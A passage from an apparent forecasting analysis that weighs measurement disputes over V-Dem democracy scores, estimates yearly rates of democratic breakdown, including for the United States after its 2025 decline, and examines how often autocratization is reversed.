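V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They point out that experts answer narrow questions with defined answers rather than rating "democracy" as a whole. Two of the EDI's five components, the share of citizens with the vote and whether officials are elected, are factual. The researchers then looked for signs of shared pessimism among the experts.

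If experts everywhere had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen in most countries. Between 2012 and 2022, the EDI fell by a statistically clear amount in 32 countries and rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no clear change. One-year changes have also, if anything, become less alike across countries. This is good evidence against a large, uniform drift, but weaker evidence against a small one. Experts mostly choose among four or five answers, so a slightly more pessimistic expert changes an answer only if the country was already close to the line between two of them. A small shift in mood among all experts could therefore lower scores in just a few countries.

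Experts can also revise their old ratings when they add a new year. Knutsen and colleagues reason that someone who had become more pessimistic would mark down earlier years too. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any of the ratings behind the EDI in 2019 or later, and those who did showed no tendency toward pessimism. But most experts may leave their old ratings alone, and an expert who rates 2023 by a harsher standard without revisiting 2013 produces the false decline that worries Little and Meng.

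Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time, V-Dem's model probably could not correct for it. Since 2020 V-Dem has asked newly recruited experts to rate selected dates back to 1900 as well as recent years, which should give them a longer frame of reference.

For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues attached a short survey to V-Dem's 2024 coding round, which 334 experts, about a fifth of those eligible, completed. The respondents were pessimistic, with 88% saying democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade.

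To test whether this view affects how experts judge single countries, the researchers asked roughly half of them about the world first and then about their own country. The others got the questions in the opposite order. Experts asked about the world first rated their own country's democratic trend at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

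The survey also included a decoy question about restaurant quality. Thinking about global democracy beforehand significantly lowered that rating, from 0.71 to 0.63. The experiment does not quite establish Marquardt and colleagues' conclusion that experts can keep their own subject separate from the general mood. The 95% confidence interval for the democracy question runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so it includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Also, every expert had already read years of bad news, so one survey question could add little to its effect.

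The most useful result for a forecaster is that, in the actual ratings, experts who were more pessimistic about the world had recorded slightly worse trends in their own countries since 2012. Marquardt and colleagues simulated one panel as pessimistic as the real one and another that was optimistic to the same degree. The typical indicator fell by 3% of its range with the first panel and rose by 4% with the second, so the estimated effect of the real panel's pessimism is about 3.5% of the range.

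Even that may be too high, since an expert who sees democracy decline at home may infer that it is declining worldwide. If the full effect carried through to the EDI, it would shift the index by about 0.035, though the index's factual components should make the shift smaller. A shift of 0.035 is trivial compared with Hungary's decline, but it is about a third of the threshold for an episode.

### Damage that election results miss

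The V-Dem researchers also argue that modern leaders avoid the blatant acts that objective indicators capture. For example, a government can pressure broadcasters and fill the courts with loyalists instead of stuffing ballot boxes.

One indicator in Little and Meng's index gives a country the top score for legislative competition if the largest party holds less than 75% of the seats. Fidesz's two-thirds majorities were below that threshold, so Hungary would have kept the top score while Orbán rewrote the constitution and the election law.

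Little and Meng answer that if leaders were getting better at subtle methods, they should still be winning elections more often and by bigger margins. And if leaders had switched because blatant methods now have worse consequences for them, there should be fewer violations overall. The first argument assumes that leaders are otherwise as popular as before. A government that governs badly and tilts elections in its favor may win about as often as an honest and competent one. Little and Meng raise this possibility but know of no evidence for it.

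Their index also has serious faults as a measure of individual countries, a use they advise against. Knutsen and colleagues found that China got a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four indicators had data and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey got its highest score in 1980, the year the army seized power. Data are also more often missing for countries whose EDI is falling, which hides some of the decline the index is meant to detect.

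*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle course by using observable facts to predict the scores that existing democracy indices would give. The predicted scores do show backsliding, but it starts later and is milder than in some of the original indices, and the average level of democracy has declined modestly at most. John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, who co-wrote the paper, also signed the V-Dem reply, so this result does not come from V-Dem's opponents. It suggests that part of the recorded decline is either exaggerated or not captured by observable indicators, though the method cannot show which.

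Some individual scores are hard to explain. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a comment that sides with Little and Meng, gives the example of Ukraine, where V-Dem recorded a decline even though the new government held relatively free elections, allowed varied media and arrested no opposition leaders. The comment offers only guesses about the experts' reasons. V-Dem publishes every expert's ratings, but the ratings don't show why the experts chose them.

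### What pessimism would do to the hazard

Suppose drift lowers every country's EDI by 0.03 over a decade. A democracy with a real fall of 0.08 would then be recorded as falling 0.11 and counted as an onset. A real fall of 0.02 would still be too small to count, and Hungary's fall is large enough to count even without the drift.

The counts for 1993 to 2019 limit how much pessimistic coding could have inflated these rates. If it produced all 23 declines without a recorded breakdown, the onset hazard would drop from 2.7% to about 1.6% a year, or from 4.5 to 2.7 times the rate of successful coups. The breakdown hazard would stay at 1.5%.

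That scenario would also erase the whole rise in the onset hazard from its pre-1993 level of 1.7%. So a claim that democracies now start to decline more often is much more vulnerable to Little and Meng's objection than a claim about how often they break down. The scenario is too harsh to be true, though, because India was one of the 23 and V-Dem has since recorded a breakdown there.

Drift can also create false breakdowns, but only in countries close to the boundary between democracy and autocracy, and only if it lasts long enough to meet the dataset's conditions for a breakdown. The borderline cases in the current list could change the count of 15 by two at most, which gives a fair idea of how large this error could be.

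If the V-Dem researchers are right, neither hazard needs correcting for the experts' mood. If leaders' methods are also getting subtler, experts could even overlook some early declines, which would then be missing from the scores.

In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024), Daniel Treisman suggests three reasons why people who interpret the evidence may overestimate the danger to democracy. They judge vivid events as more likely, and Erdoğan and Orbán have become vivid examples. They give bad news more weight than good. And they confuse how often failing democracies show a warning sign with how often democracies that show the sign go on to fail.

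This last mistake is easy to put into numbers. Suppose 2% of elected leaders go on to end democracy, and 90% of those attack the press first. If 30% of all elected leaders attack the press, the chance that a leader who does so will end democracy is

(0.02 × 0.90) / 0.30 = 6%

The warning sign triples the risk, but the risk is still far below the 90% a worried observer may have in mind. These figures are invented, and Treisman presents all three biases as plausible hypotheses, without evidence that they explain today's anxiety. He also considers biases in the opposite direction, such as people's wish to believe their political system is sound, and thinks they are probably weaker.

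Treisman's point is a reason for forecasters to start from a counted rate and to be careful about raising it when a current leader resembles Orbán. He offers no evidence about V-Dem's coders in particular, so his point doesn't justify lowering the counted rate itself.

### How the estimates change between releases

Some episodes' start dates shift by years when V-Dem recalculates its scores. Maerz and colleagues dated India's decline from 2002, but Nord and colleagues date it from 2009. The change barely affects the hazard, because India still contributes one onset and its seven extra years at risk lower the hazard by only about 0.01 percentage points.

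The change in India's outcome is more important. Maerz and colleagues listed it as unknown at the end of 2019, but V-Dem now dates a breakdown to 2017, a year the earlier data already covered.

The different dates for the United States probably mark two separate declines, not another revision. Maerz and colleagues found a decline under way since 2015. Nord and colleagues list the country as a new case, with 2023 as the last year before the new decline began. A forecaster who treats the second date as a correction of the first would probably miss an onset.

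The list of autocratizing countries also changed a good deal in a year, with 10 episodes joining and 11 leaving, which took the total from 45 to 44. Few of these changes corrected mistakes. V-Dem marks nine of the 11 episodes that left as finished, and the other two, in Sierra Leone and Sudan, have hovered around the thresholds for several years.

Three of the nine finished episodes had ended much earlier, the Comoros' in 2020 and those of Bangladesh and Tanzania in 2021. They stayed on the list because the rules keep an episode open for up to five years in case of another fall. The list for any given year therefore includes some declines that have already stopped. It also misses some that have begun, such as Croatia's.

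Coder drift would matter most in cases like the United Kingdom, another new entry. Nord and colleagues attribute its decline largely to declines in freedom of expression and media freedom, which experts rate. The decline may well be real, but election results couldn't confirm or refute it.

### Other measures of democracy and other thresholds

The choice of democracy measure changes the number of breakdowns more than any plausible drift would. Maerz and colleagues compared their episodes with Polity, with Boix, Miller and Rosato's data, and with a binary dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland that covers only 1946 to 2008. The table shows where the breakdowns in each of these datasets fall, counting a country as a democracy in Polity if it scores at least 6.

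| | Boix–Miller–Rosato | Polity | Cheibub–Gandhi–Vreeland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In one of V-Dem's 65 breakdown episodes | 26 | 30 | 11 |
| In a decline that began when V-Dem already saw an autocracy | 35 | 22 | 32 |
| In another kind of episode | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| Outside any episode | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 84 | 82 | 64 |

(The column for Polity adds up to three fewer than the total in the article.)

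V-Dem's count of democratic breakdowns is lower than the two others that cover a similar period, which doesn't fit the suspicion that its experts exaggerate breakdowns. The main reason is probably that V-Dem's researchers set a higher bar for calling a country a democracy. A lower bar adds both breakdowns and democracy-years, so the number of breakdowns per democracy-year could rise or fall. A forecaster therefore needs to take both figures from the same dataset.

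With a binary cutoff, a drop of a few points on Polity's scale can also produce a startling result. Little and Meng note that Polity lowered the American score from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election, to 7 in 2019 and to 5 in 2020. If a democracy must score at least 6, the United States would count as a breakdown in 2020, with the same score as Somalia and Haiti. They reject that result as implausible, and V-Dem still classed the country as a democracy at the end of 2025.

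The count of breakdowns in the episodes data is also sensitive to how large a yearly fall must be to start an episode, as Williamson and colleagues' results for Turkey and Venezuela showed. It should be much less sensitive to the minimum total fall of 0.10, because most democracies have to fall considerably further than that to become autocracies. Raising that minimum would mainly remove shallow declines that democracy survived, which would lower the onset hazard and raise the share of declines that end in breakdown.

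### Are coup counts more reliable?

Expert-coded scores can probably be trusted to count successful coups. Whether soldiers have removed a president and held power for a week is a matter of public record and doesn't depend on an expert's judgment. Failed attempts are harder to count, because someone has to decide whether a plot became an overt act.

The rate of coups against democracies is less reliable than the list of coups, because calculating it also requires a measure of democracy. For example, the datasets in Maerz and colleagues' comparison disagree about Argentina under Juan Perón. Only Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's dataset treats his election in 1946 as a transition to democracy, so the coup that removed him in the mid-1950s counts as ending a democracy only in their data.

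Such disagreements affect the coup rate more than the breakdown rate because there are so few coups. Reclassifying one of the 12 successful coups since 1993 changes the coup rate by 8%, while reclassifying one of the 36 breakdowns changes the breakdown rate by 3%. Five of the 12 coups are known to match a breakdown in V-Dem's data. If V-Dem had already classed the country as an autocracy before each of the other seven, the coup rate would be about 0.3% a year instead of 0.6%, and the gap between coups and breakdowns would be twice as wide.

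## Does the higher rate apply to rich, long-established democracies?

Rich, long-established democracies have broken down at a much lower rate than the worldwide 1.5% a year. Apart from those under foreign occupation, no democracy as rich or as old as the United States has ever broken down. But some rich, old democracies have started to decline, and V-Dem's data for 2025 show the steepest one-year fall in democracy in American history.

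American companies build much of the world's most advanced AI, but most past democratic breakdowns happened in very different countries. On V-Dem's measure, 65% of breakdowns were in countries with less than 20 years of democracy and incomes below $10,000 per person, according to *Is democracy in danger?*. The worldwide rate could therefore be far too high for the United States.

### How Treisman estimated the American risk

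Daniel Treisman, who wrote *Is democracy in danger?*, used a survival model, a statistical method for estimating how the risk of an event varies with time and circumstances. The version that uses the Polity index covers 3,656 country-years of democracy, starting in the 19th century. Its predictors are:

- income per person and economic growth
- the country's years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and latest democracy score
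- whether it has a presidential system
- how democratic its neighbors are
- whether the Cold War has ended
- how fast democracies have been growing compared with other countries

In simplified form, the hazard for a democracy of age *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *p* × *t*^(*p* − 1) × e^(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a predictor, each *b* is an effect estimated from the data, and *p* determines whether the risk rises or falls with age. Because the predictors are in the exponent, a change in any of them multiplies the risk. In the Polity version, an extra percentage point of growth multiplies the risk by 0.92, a previous breakdown by 4.35, and a doubling of income by about 0.65. Presidential systems made no clear difference.

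Treisman fitted the model separately to several measures of democracy and used the latest data to estimate the yearly risk for a country like the United States.

| Measure | Event | Yearly risk | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polity | Falls below the democracy threshold | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 |
| V-Dem | Stops being a democracy | 0.07% | 1 in 1,400 |
| Freedom House | Loses its "free" rating | 0.6% | 1 in 170 |
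| Lexical Index | Stops being an electoral democracy | 0.00002% | 1 in 5 million |

The V-Dem estimate is about a twentieth of the worldwide breakdown rate. The Freedom House figure is higher at least partly because a country can lose its "free" rating without becoming an autocracy. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and the huge gap between the lowest and highest estimates supports his warning. The published version of the paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), still describes the American risk as extremely low.

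In a 2018 article for Good Authority, Treisman had put the American risk in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000. He estimated that the risk was 78 times as high in Weimar Germany in 1932, and 203 times as high in Chile in 1972, the year before its military coup. In the later paper, which uses the United States in 2018 for comparison, the ratios are 115 for Germany and 234 for Chile. For the American risk to match Chile's, the economy would have to shrink by 62% in a year on the Polity version, or by 42% on the V-Dem version.

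The model's estimate of Weimar Germany's chance of breaking down just before Hitler took power was only about 5%, even though that was 115 times the American risk. None of the predictors measures the strength of extremist parties. The model can identify fragile kinds of country, but a political crisis affects its estimates only through economic growth or the democracy score.

### Wealth as protection

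Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, reached a similar conclusion with different methods. They studied 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019 and estimated the chance that an average early 21st-century democracy would last 20 years at different levels of non-oil income. The last column of the table converts their results into a constant yearly risk.

| Income per person | Chance of surviving 20 years | Equivalent yearly risk |
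| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | Slightly over 1 in 3 | About 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

At $20,000 the risk is about a tenth of the worldwide breakdown rate, but it is still two to four times Treisman's V-Dem and Polity estimates for the United States, which is much richer.

Brownlee and Miao also found that most declining democracies survived. Between 2000 and 2019, 30 democratic periods included a fall of at least 0.10 in the EDI. Eight of them (27%) ended in breakdown, compared with 77% in the episodes data.

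Much of the gap probably comes from how they define a breakdown. They use the Lexical Index, which tests whether elections are competitive, and count Hungary under Viktor Orbán as a democracy that survived. They expected ordinary political outcomes for Orbán, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and the governing party in Poland, and all three have since lost elections. By V-Dem's definition, Hungarian democracy had already broken down. A forecaster worried about a leader who controls the state but still holds elections needs V-Dem's definition, which gives a less reassuring result.

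Wealth may also protect better against coups than against takeovers by elected leaders. In Treisman's Polity data, doubling a country's income cuts the risk of a coup by about 43% and of a takeover by the incumbent by about 33%, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates. Brownlee and Miao treat Argentina's income in 1975, about $16,000 per person in today's terms, as the level above which democracies have rarely failed. Turkey's income was 70% above that level when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ended its democracy.

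### Too few failures to learn from

Both estimates for rich countries have the same weakness, which is that democracy has almost never broken down in such countries. The highest income at which Treisman records a breakdown is $26,000, in Hungary in 2018, and the longest-lived democracy to break down was Greece's in 1915, after 52 years. American income was $55,000 in 2018, and the country had been a democracy for 98 years by V-Dem's measure or 218 by Polity's.

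The model's estimate comes from extending a curve beyond those limits. All else equal, moving from Hungary's income to America's cuts the estimated risk by another 37% in the Polity version. No breakdown has ever happened in that range, so the size of the cut comes from assuming that the effect of income follows the same curve as it does among poorer countries.

The absence of breakdowns can prove little about how low the yearly risk is. If the yearly risk is *h*, the chance of no breakdowns in *N* country-years is (1 − *h*)^*N*. This is about 5% when *h* is 3/*N*, so 3/*N* is roughly the highest yearly risk that is still plausible after *N* country-years without a breakdown. Even if all 3,656 country-years in the Polity model came from democracies as rich and old as the United States, and none had broken down, a risk of 0.08%, twice Treisman's estimate, would still be plausible. With a more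 realistic 1,000 country-years, the limit is 0.3%.

A recent rise in risk would be even harder to rule out. If there are 25 rich, old democracies and something important changed for all of them ten years ago, they have only 250 country-years under the new conditions. Even if none of them broke down in that time, the yearly risk could be as high as 1.2%, close to the worldwide rate. These figures are upper limits, not best guesses, but a good record since 1945 doesn't rule out a much higher risk today.

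Treisman tested the model's predictions by fitting it to earlier data and ranking countries by their risk over the last five years of each dataset. Depending on the measure of democracy, the model had an 84% to 100% chance of ranking a country whose democracy broke down above one whose democracy survived. This is good evidence that the model can tell fragile democracies from safe ones. But the test can't show whether the risk for the safest is 1 in 2,500 or 1 in 300, because either would produce few breakdowns to check.

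A second test was less successful on V-Dem's measure. Using only income and state strength as predictors, and only data up to 1999, Treisman predicted 19 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018, but 40 occurred. Adding economic growth and democratic history raised the prediction to 46, so the underestimate may reflect the choice of predictors more than a change in the world. On the other three measures, the model with only income and state strength was almost exactly right.

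Polity's score for 2020 implies that American democracy broke down only two years after the last year in Treisman's estimate. Treisman considers that score inconsistent with Polity's own criteria. If the score was right, either a very rare event happened almost immediately or his estimate was much too low.

### What might have changed in rich democracies

Yascha Mounk disagreed with Brownlee and Miao in a published exchange. In 2017 he and Roberto Foa had argued that falling support for liberal democracy, especially among the young, threatened democracy in the West. If they were right, a country's income and the age of its democracy would be less useful to forecasters than they used to be.

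Treisman doubts this explanation because, in survey data, changes in public support had no measurable effect on the scores of liberal democracies. In Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States, support tended to rise as liberal democracy declined. These results do not rule out that partisan loyalty has become more dangerous.

Berman (2026), in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, argues that wealth alone never protected democracy. According to the postwar theorists she discusses, economic growth helped because it usually produced a large middle class, less inequality and social divisions that cut across one another. People who disagreed about religion might share economic interests, which made compromise easier. She argues that growth no longer has these effects in the United States, where inequality has risen sharply and partisan, ideological and social identities increasingly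 line up.

Her main historical example is Germany, which was the richest country on the continent before the First World War but lost its democracy in 1933. The example is weaker than it sounds because the Weimar Republic was young and in the middle of a depression, and Treisman's model already accounts for both. But it raises the question of whether absolute or relative wealth protects democracies, since Germany was rich for its time but poor by today's standards. If it is relative wealth, a fixed threshold such as $16,000 will become less reassuring as the world gets richer.

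Treisman's results also count against Berman's argument about inequality, since he found no link between high inequality and breakdown. He could not test her argument about polarization because he rejected the V-Dem measure he considered, which rated the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Rwanda in 1994, the year of its genocide. The best estimate of the American risk therefore omits polarization, the change that worries Berman most directly.

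### The United States since 2025

The US score on the LDI fell by 24% in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues now class the country as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in over 50 years. The table gives the scores from V-Dem and from Nord and colleagues.

| Measure (0 to 1) | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
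| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Checks by the legislature | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Checks by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Congress accounts for the largest fall. Nord and colleagues conclude that Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. In 2025, President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Trump also dismissed inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. The courts resisted more than Congress did. For instance, four federal judges ruled against orders targeting law firms that had represented Trump's opponents.

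V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 LDI, with about a two-in-three chance that the true value falls within it. Even the top of that range is well below the 2024 score of 0.75, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the fall.

The American decline has been so fast that it is hard to find a reference class. Orbán took more than four years to lower Hungary's LDI by as much as the US score has fallen since 2023. Aleksandar Vučić took eight years in Serbia, and Narendra Modi and Erdoğan each took about a decade in India and Turkey. Nord and colleagues call the American case the fastest executive aggrandizement in modern history, and cite a similar assessment in a 2025 comparison by McKenzie Carrier and Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment.

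Six one-year falls since 2000 were larger than the American one, and all six followed a military coup or a self-coup. Going back to 1789, V-Dem finds only 36 larger falls in more than 25,000 country-years, and The Nation (2026) reports that most cases of such rapid decline came from coups or invasions. An elected American president has therefore damaged democracy at a speed that usually requires force. The American case does not closely match either the slow takeovers or the coups, so a forecaster should be less confident in a rate based on only one of those groups.

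The US EDI score is still far above those of countries where elected leaders have ended democracy, such as Hungary (0.42 in 2025) and India (0.38). Another fall as large as the one in 2025 would lower the US score to 0.64. But the 2025 ratings for elections were carried over from the 2024 vote, so their stability is not evidence of how the administration will treat the next election.

### The November 2026 midterms

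The federal government had tried to gain more control over the midterm elections, which the states run. According to Nord and colleagues, the Justice Department requested voter records from nearly every state and sued 24 that refused. Trump also ordered new proof-of-citizenship requirements and limits on voting by mail, but courts blocked many of the order's provisions.

*USA* (2026), published by the civil society group CIVICUS the day before the vote, describes a contest tilted by aggressive gerrymandering, error-prone citizenship checks and threats against election officials. It also reports that armed agents had questioned voters. The United States did not invite the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to observe the election, and the organization's election-monitoring office, ODIHR (2026), publicly regretted that decision.

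Voting on November 3 nevertheless went well. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reported small glitches but few major problems. In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly all voters who backed Democratic candidates and 81% of those who backed Republicans were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately (Van Green, 2026, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*).

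Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) gives preparation much of the credit for the smooth midterms. Campaign Legal Center's *What are the key takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections?* describes an unprecedented federal attempt to interfere and says the center successfully opposed it. Both organizations have an interest in showing that their election work is effective, but their accounts fit the court rulings against Trump's order.

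The midterms are good evidence that the administration did not control how the states ran the vote. They are weaker evidence that the contest was fair, because gerrymandering and changes to the voter rolls can affect the result without disrupting election day. V-Dem's next release will include new ratings for American elections, which could raise or lower the EDI.

### How the decline changes the estimate

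The United States has had an onset of autocratization but no breakdown of democracy. Treisman estimated only the risk of breakdown, so the events of 2025 do not refute his figure. They do change one of his predictors, because the V-Dem version of the model includes the country's latest EDI score.

In that version, a fall of 0.10 in the EDI multiplies the risk of breakdown by about 3.6. Applying this to Treisman's 0.07% gives roughly 0.26% a year, or 1 in 390. The update is approximate, partly because his estimate dates from Trump's first term, when American democracy was already in decline, and because V-Dem has since revised its scores. The model also uses only the level of the score, so a country that has just fallen to 0.74 gets the same estimate as one that has been there for decades, if their other predictors match.

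Declining democracies in the episodes data broke down at a much higher rate, about 12% a year from 1993 to 2019. The right number for the United States depends on whether wealth and age mainly prevent declines or mainly stop them from ending in breakdown. If they mainly prevent declines, the United States has already lost most of its protection.

The American record points to the second possibility. V-Dem's researchers have recorded the country as declining in at least seven of the 33 years from 1993 to 2025 (2015 to 2019, then 2024 and 2025). That is 21% of the time, compared with 12% for democracies in general. For Treisman's 0.07% to be right as an average over those years, the risk during a decline would have to be

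0.07% / 0.21 = 0.33% a year

This probably overstates how often rich democracies decline, since the United States stands out because it is declining. If a typical rich, old democracy spent only 5% of its time in decline, the same calculation would give 1.4%. With either figure, Treisman's estimate can be right only if wealth and age make a declining democracy many times less likely to break down than the average declining democracy.

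Few cases could test this. American democracy survived its first decline under Trump, when the LDI fell from 0.85 to 0.73, but the index had recovered only to 0.79 by 2023. Hungary was less than half as rich and a much younger democracy, and by V-Dem's rules its democracy did not survive the decline. The 12% rate is almost certainly too high for the United States today, because it comes mostly from poorer and younger democracies. The 0.3% rate is better treated as a minimum, because it still relies on Treisman's extrapolation and does not account for the speed of the fall.

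## How often is a leader's capture of power complete and lasting?

Many leaders who end a democracy never gain complete control. At least half of the democratic breakdowns since 1994 were later reversed, though few of the recoveries remained stable for long. Forecasts of AI-enabled seizures of power usually concern something worse than a breakdown, so it helps to separate four events.

| Event | What has happened | Example |
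| --- | --- | --- |
| Onset | A democracy has started a substantial decline | United States, 2025 |
| Breakdown into electoral autocracy | Elections are no longer free and fair enough, but the opposition can still win | Hungary, 2018 |
| Rule without effective opposition | No party, court or election can block or remove the leader | Nicaragua, 2025 |
| Irreversible rule | Nobody could remove the leader or the leader's successors | None known |

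Episode data mostly record when autocratization begins and when democracy breaks down. An AI-enabled seizure would be closer to rule without effective opposition, and the most pessimistic forecasts are about irreversible rule. The 1.5% breakdown rate is a poor estimate for either outcome because it includes Viktor Orbán's Hungary, where the leader's capture of power was not complete.

### Most declines end in breakdown, and many breakdowns are reversed

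V-Dem's researchers call an autocratization episode a U-turn when it is halted and followed by renewed democratization. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) counted these cases from 1900 to 2022. They paired each finished decline with any recovery that began within five years of the decline's final year. Both the fall and the rise had to be at least 0.10 on the EDI. They admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but it gives most countries time to hold at least one election.

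The army seized power in Argentina in 1966 and again in 1976, and stayed for about seven years each time. Only the first case counts as a U-turn, because the gap between decline and recovery after the second coup was six years, which is over the limit. Argentina still became a democracy again, so the absence of a U-turn doesn't mean that autocracy is permanent.

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues found that 98 of 204 finished declines (48%) were reversed. An updated count by Nord (2025) gives 102 of 198 (52%). Among finished declines since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 (70%) were reversed, but another 40 declines were still under way in 2022. If none of those were reversed, the share would be 37%. The final figure will probably be below 70%, because declines that reverse quickly also finish quickly, which leaves the more persistent ones in the unfinished group.

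These totals include declines that began in autocracies. Nord and Lindberg (2025), who counted 64 declines in democracies since 1994 in a V-Dem policy brief, also give U-turn figures for those declines alone. From these we can work out roughly where all 64 stood at the end of 2023.

| Situation at the end of 2023 | Declines |
| --- | --- |
| Democracy survived the decline | 8 |
| Still a democracy, still declining | 15 |
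| Broke down, then made a U-turn | 22 to 27 |
| Broke down, still declining | 13 |
| Broke down, decline over, no U-turn | 1 to 6 |

(The ranges are needed because Nord and Lindberg report U-turns both as 54% of breakdowns, which implies 22, and as 42% of all declines, which implies 27.)

Most finished declines end in breakdown, yet many are reversed because democracy often recovers afterward. In the table, at most 19 of the 41 breakdowns (46%) had not been reversed. Even that share may overstate how many will last, because 13 of the 19 countries were still in decline, including Hungary, where Orbán lost power in 2026.

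Recoveries are usually full. Of the 98 reversals, 68 brought the country back to within 0.10 of its old EDI score, 23 took it at least 0.10 higher, and only seven left it at least 0.10 lower. But the counting rules make this result more likely, because they don't count a recovery smaller than 0.10 as a U-turn. Regaining the old score also doesn't always restore democracy, since 36 of those 68 countries were undemocratic both before and after (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025, *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*).

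### Why the first term matters

In an average reversal, the decline lasted 2.9 years, the score stayed low for 2.4 years, and the recovery took 3.7 years. Recovery began about five years after the decline did, or roughly one electoral term. This is partly because the counting rule excludes cases where the score stayed low for a long time, though it doesn't limit how long the decline can last. The seven countries that recovered only partially had declined for 5.6 years on average, compared with 2.3 years for those that ended up more democratic than before.

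Seven cases are too few to prove that early resistance leads to a fuller recovery. Coups also cause short, steep declines, which may be easier to undo for reasons unrelated to early resistance. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues expect gradual damage to take longer to repair, because when a junta leaves quickly, the old courts and election offices may be able to resume their work.

Still, early resistance should work better, because a leader at the end of a first term usually faces election officials and judges whom earlier governments appointed. Jair Bolsonaro was in that position in Brazil in 2022, when he lost the presidential election by less than two percentage points. His supporters stormed the Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace a week after his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took office, but the result stood. In 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to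 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

Poland's Law and Justice party governed for two terms, from 2015 to 2023. It replaced the heads of public broadcasters and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists, but it never had the two-thirds majority that let Orbán rewrite Hungary's constitution. Opposition parties won the 2023 election. Their government then had trouble reversing the changes, because the Tribunal and a president allied with Law and Justice could block its laws. Another candidate backed by Law and Justice won the presidency in 2025.

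South Korea has twice stopped a democratic decline by removing its president. Parliament impeached Park Geun-hye, and the Constitutional Court removed her in 2017. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers got past soldiers into parliament and within three hours voted to end it. Parliament then impeached him, and the court removed him in April 2025. Nord and Lindberg conclude that legislatures can do very little once autocratization has begun, but in Yoon's case the legislature acted first.

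Brazil, Poland and South Korea all remained democracies, so they are better evidence about how to avert a breakdown than about how to reverse one. Hungary shows that a late reversal is possible, but Orbán had governed for 16 years by then.

### Most recent recoveries have been unstable

Zambia recovered after a democratic breakdown. Its decline began under President Michael Sata, who took office in 2011, and continued under Edgar Lungu. Opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema, whom Lungu's government had jailed on treason charges, won the 2021 election with help from civil society groups that worked to keep the vote credible. His government repealed the law against insulting the president, but later obstructed opposition parties and passed intrusive cybercrime laws. By the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues again classed Zambia as an electoral autocracy, though close to the boundary with democracy,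 and still listed it as a U-turn.

Bianchi and colleagues argue that most of the recent recoveries are similarly fragile. Among countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, nearly 90% of those that returned after 1994 failed to hold their new level of democracy for five years, whereas about 82% of those that returned before 1994 held it. The later figure rests on only 16 recoveries, excluding five that ended too recently to judge. Two of the 16 lasted, in Mali and Malawi, but both countries became undemocratic in the sixth year.

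The test is also strict. A country fails if its EDI drops by more than 0.05 within five years, so one that slips from 0.70 to 0.64 fails even though it is still a democracy. When Cheeseman said in an interview with WBAA (2026) that 90% of U-turns don't last, listeners could easily have thought he meant that 90% of these countries became autocracies again.

A failed recovery is rarely evidence that the original leader's capture of power succeeded. Zambia's later decline happened under Hichilema, after Lungu had lost power. Sri Lanka is closer to a restoration, since voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 and elected his brother four years later. Both countries count as failures in an estimate of the risk to democracy, but Zambia does not count as a case of one person or group keeping power.

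It is also unclear whether the strengths that protect a democracy from breakdown help it recover afterward. *Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century* (Croissant and Lott 2024) studied up to 117 countries since 2000, using an index of traits that should help a democracy cope with shocks. Countries with higher scores were better at avoiding large declines and breakdowns, but the study could not confirm that they were better at recovering. Rich democracies' low risk of breakdown is therefore not evidence that they would recover quickly from one.

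### How many breakdowns remove effective opposition

V-Dem's regime types partly answer this question. At the end of 2025, democracy had broken down in 15 of the countries whose decline was still under way. Nord and colleagues class four of the 15 as closed autocracies: Burkina Faso, Libya, Mali and Niger. Soldiers seized power in three of them, and Libya's brief democracy collapsed in a civil war. None of the four became a closed autocracy through gradual capture by an elected leader.

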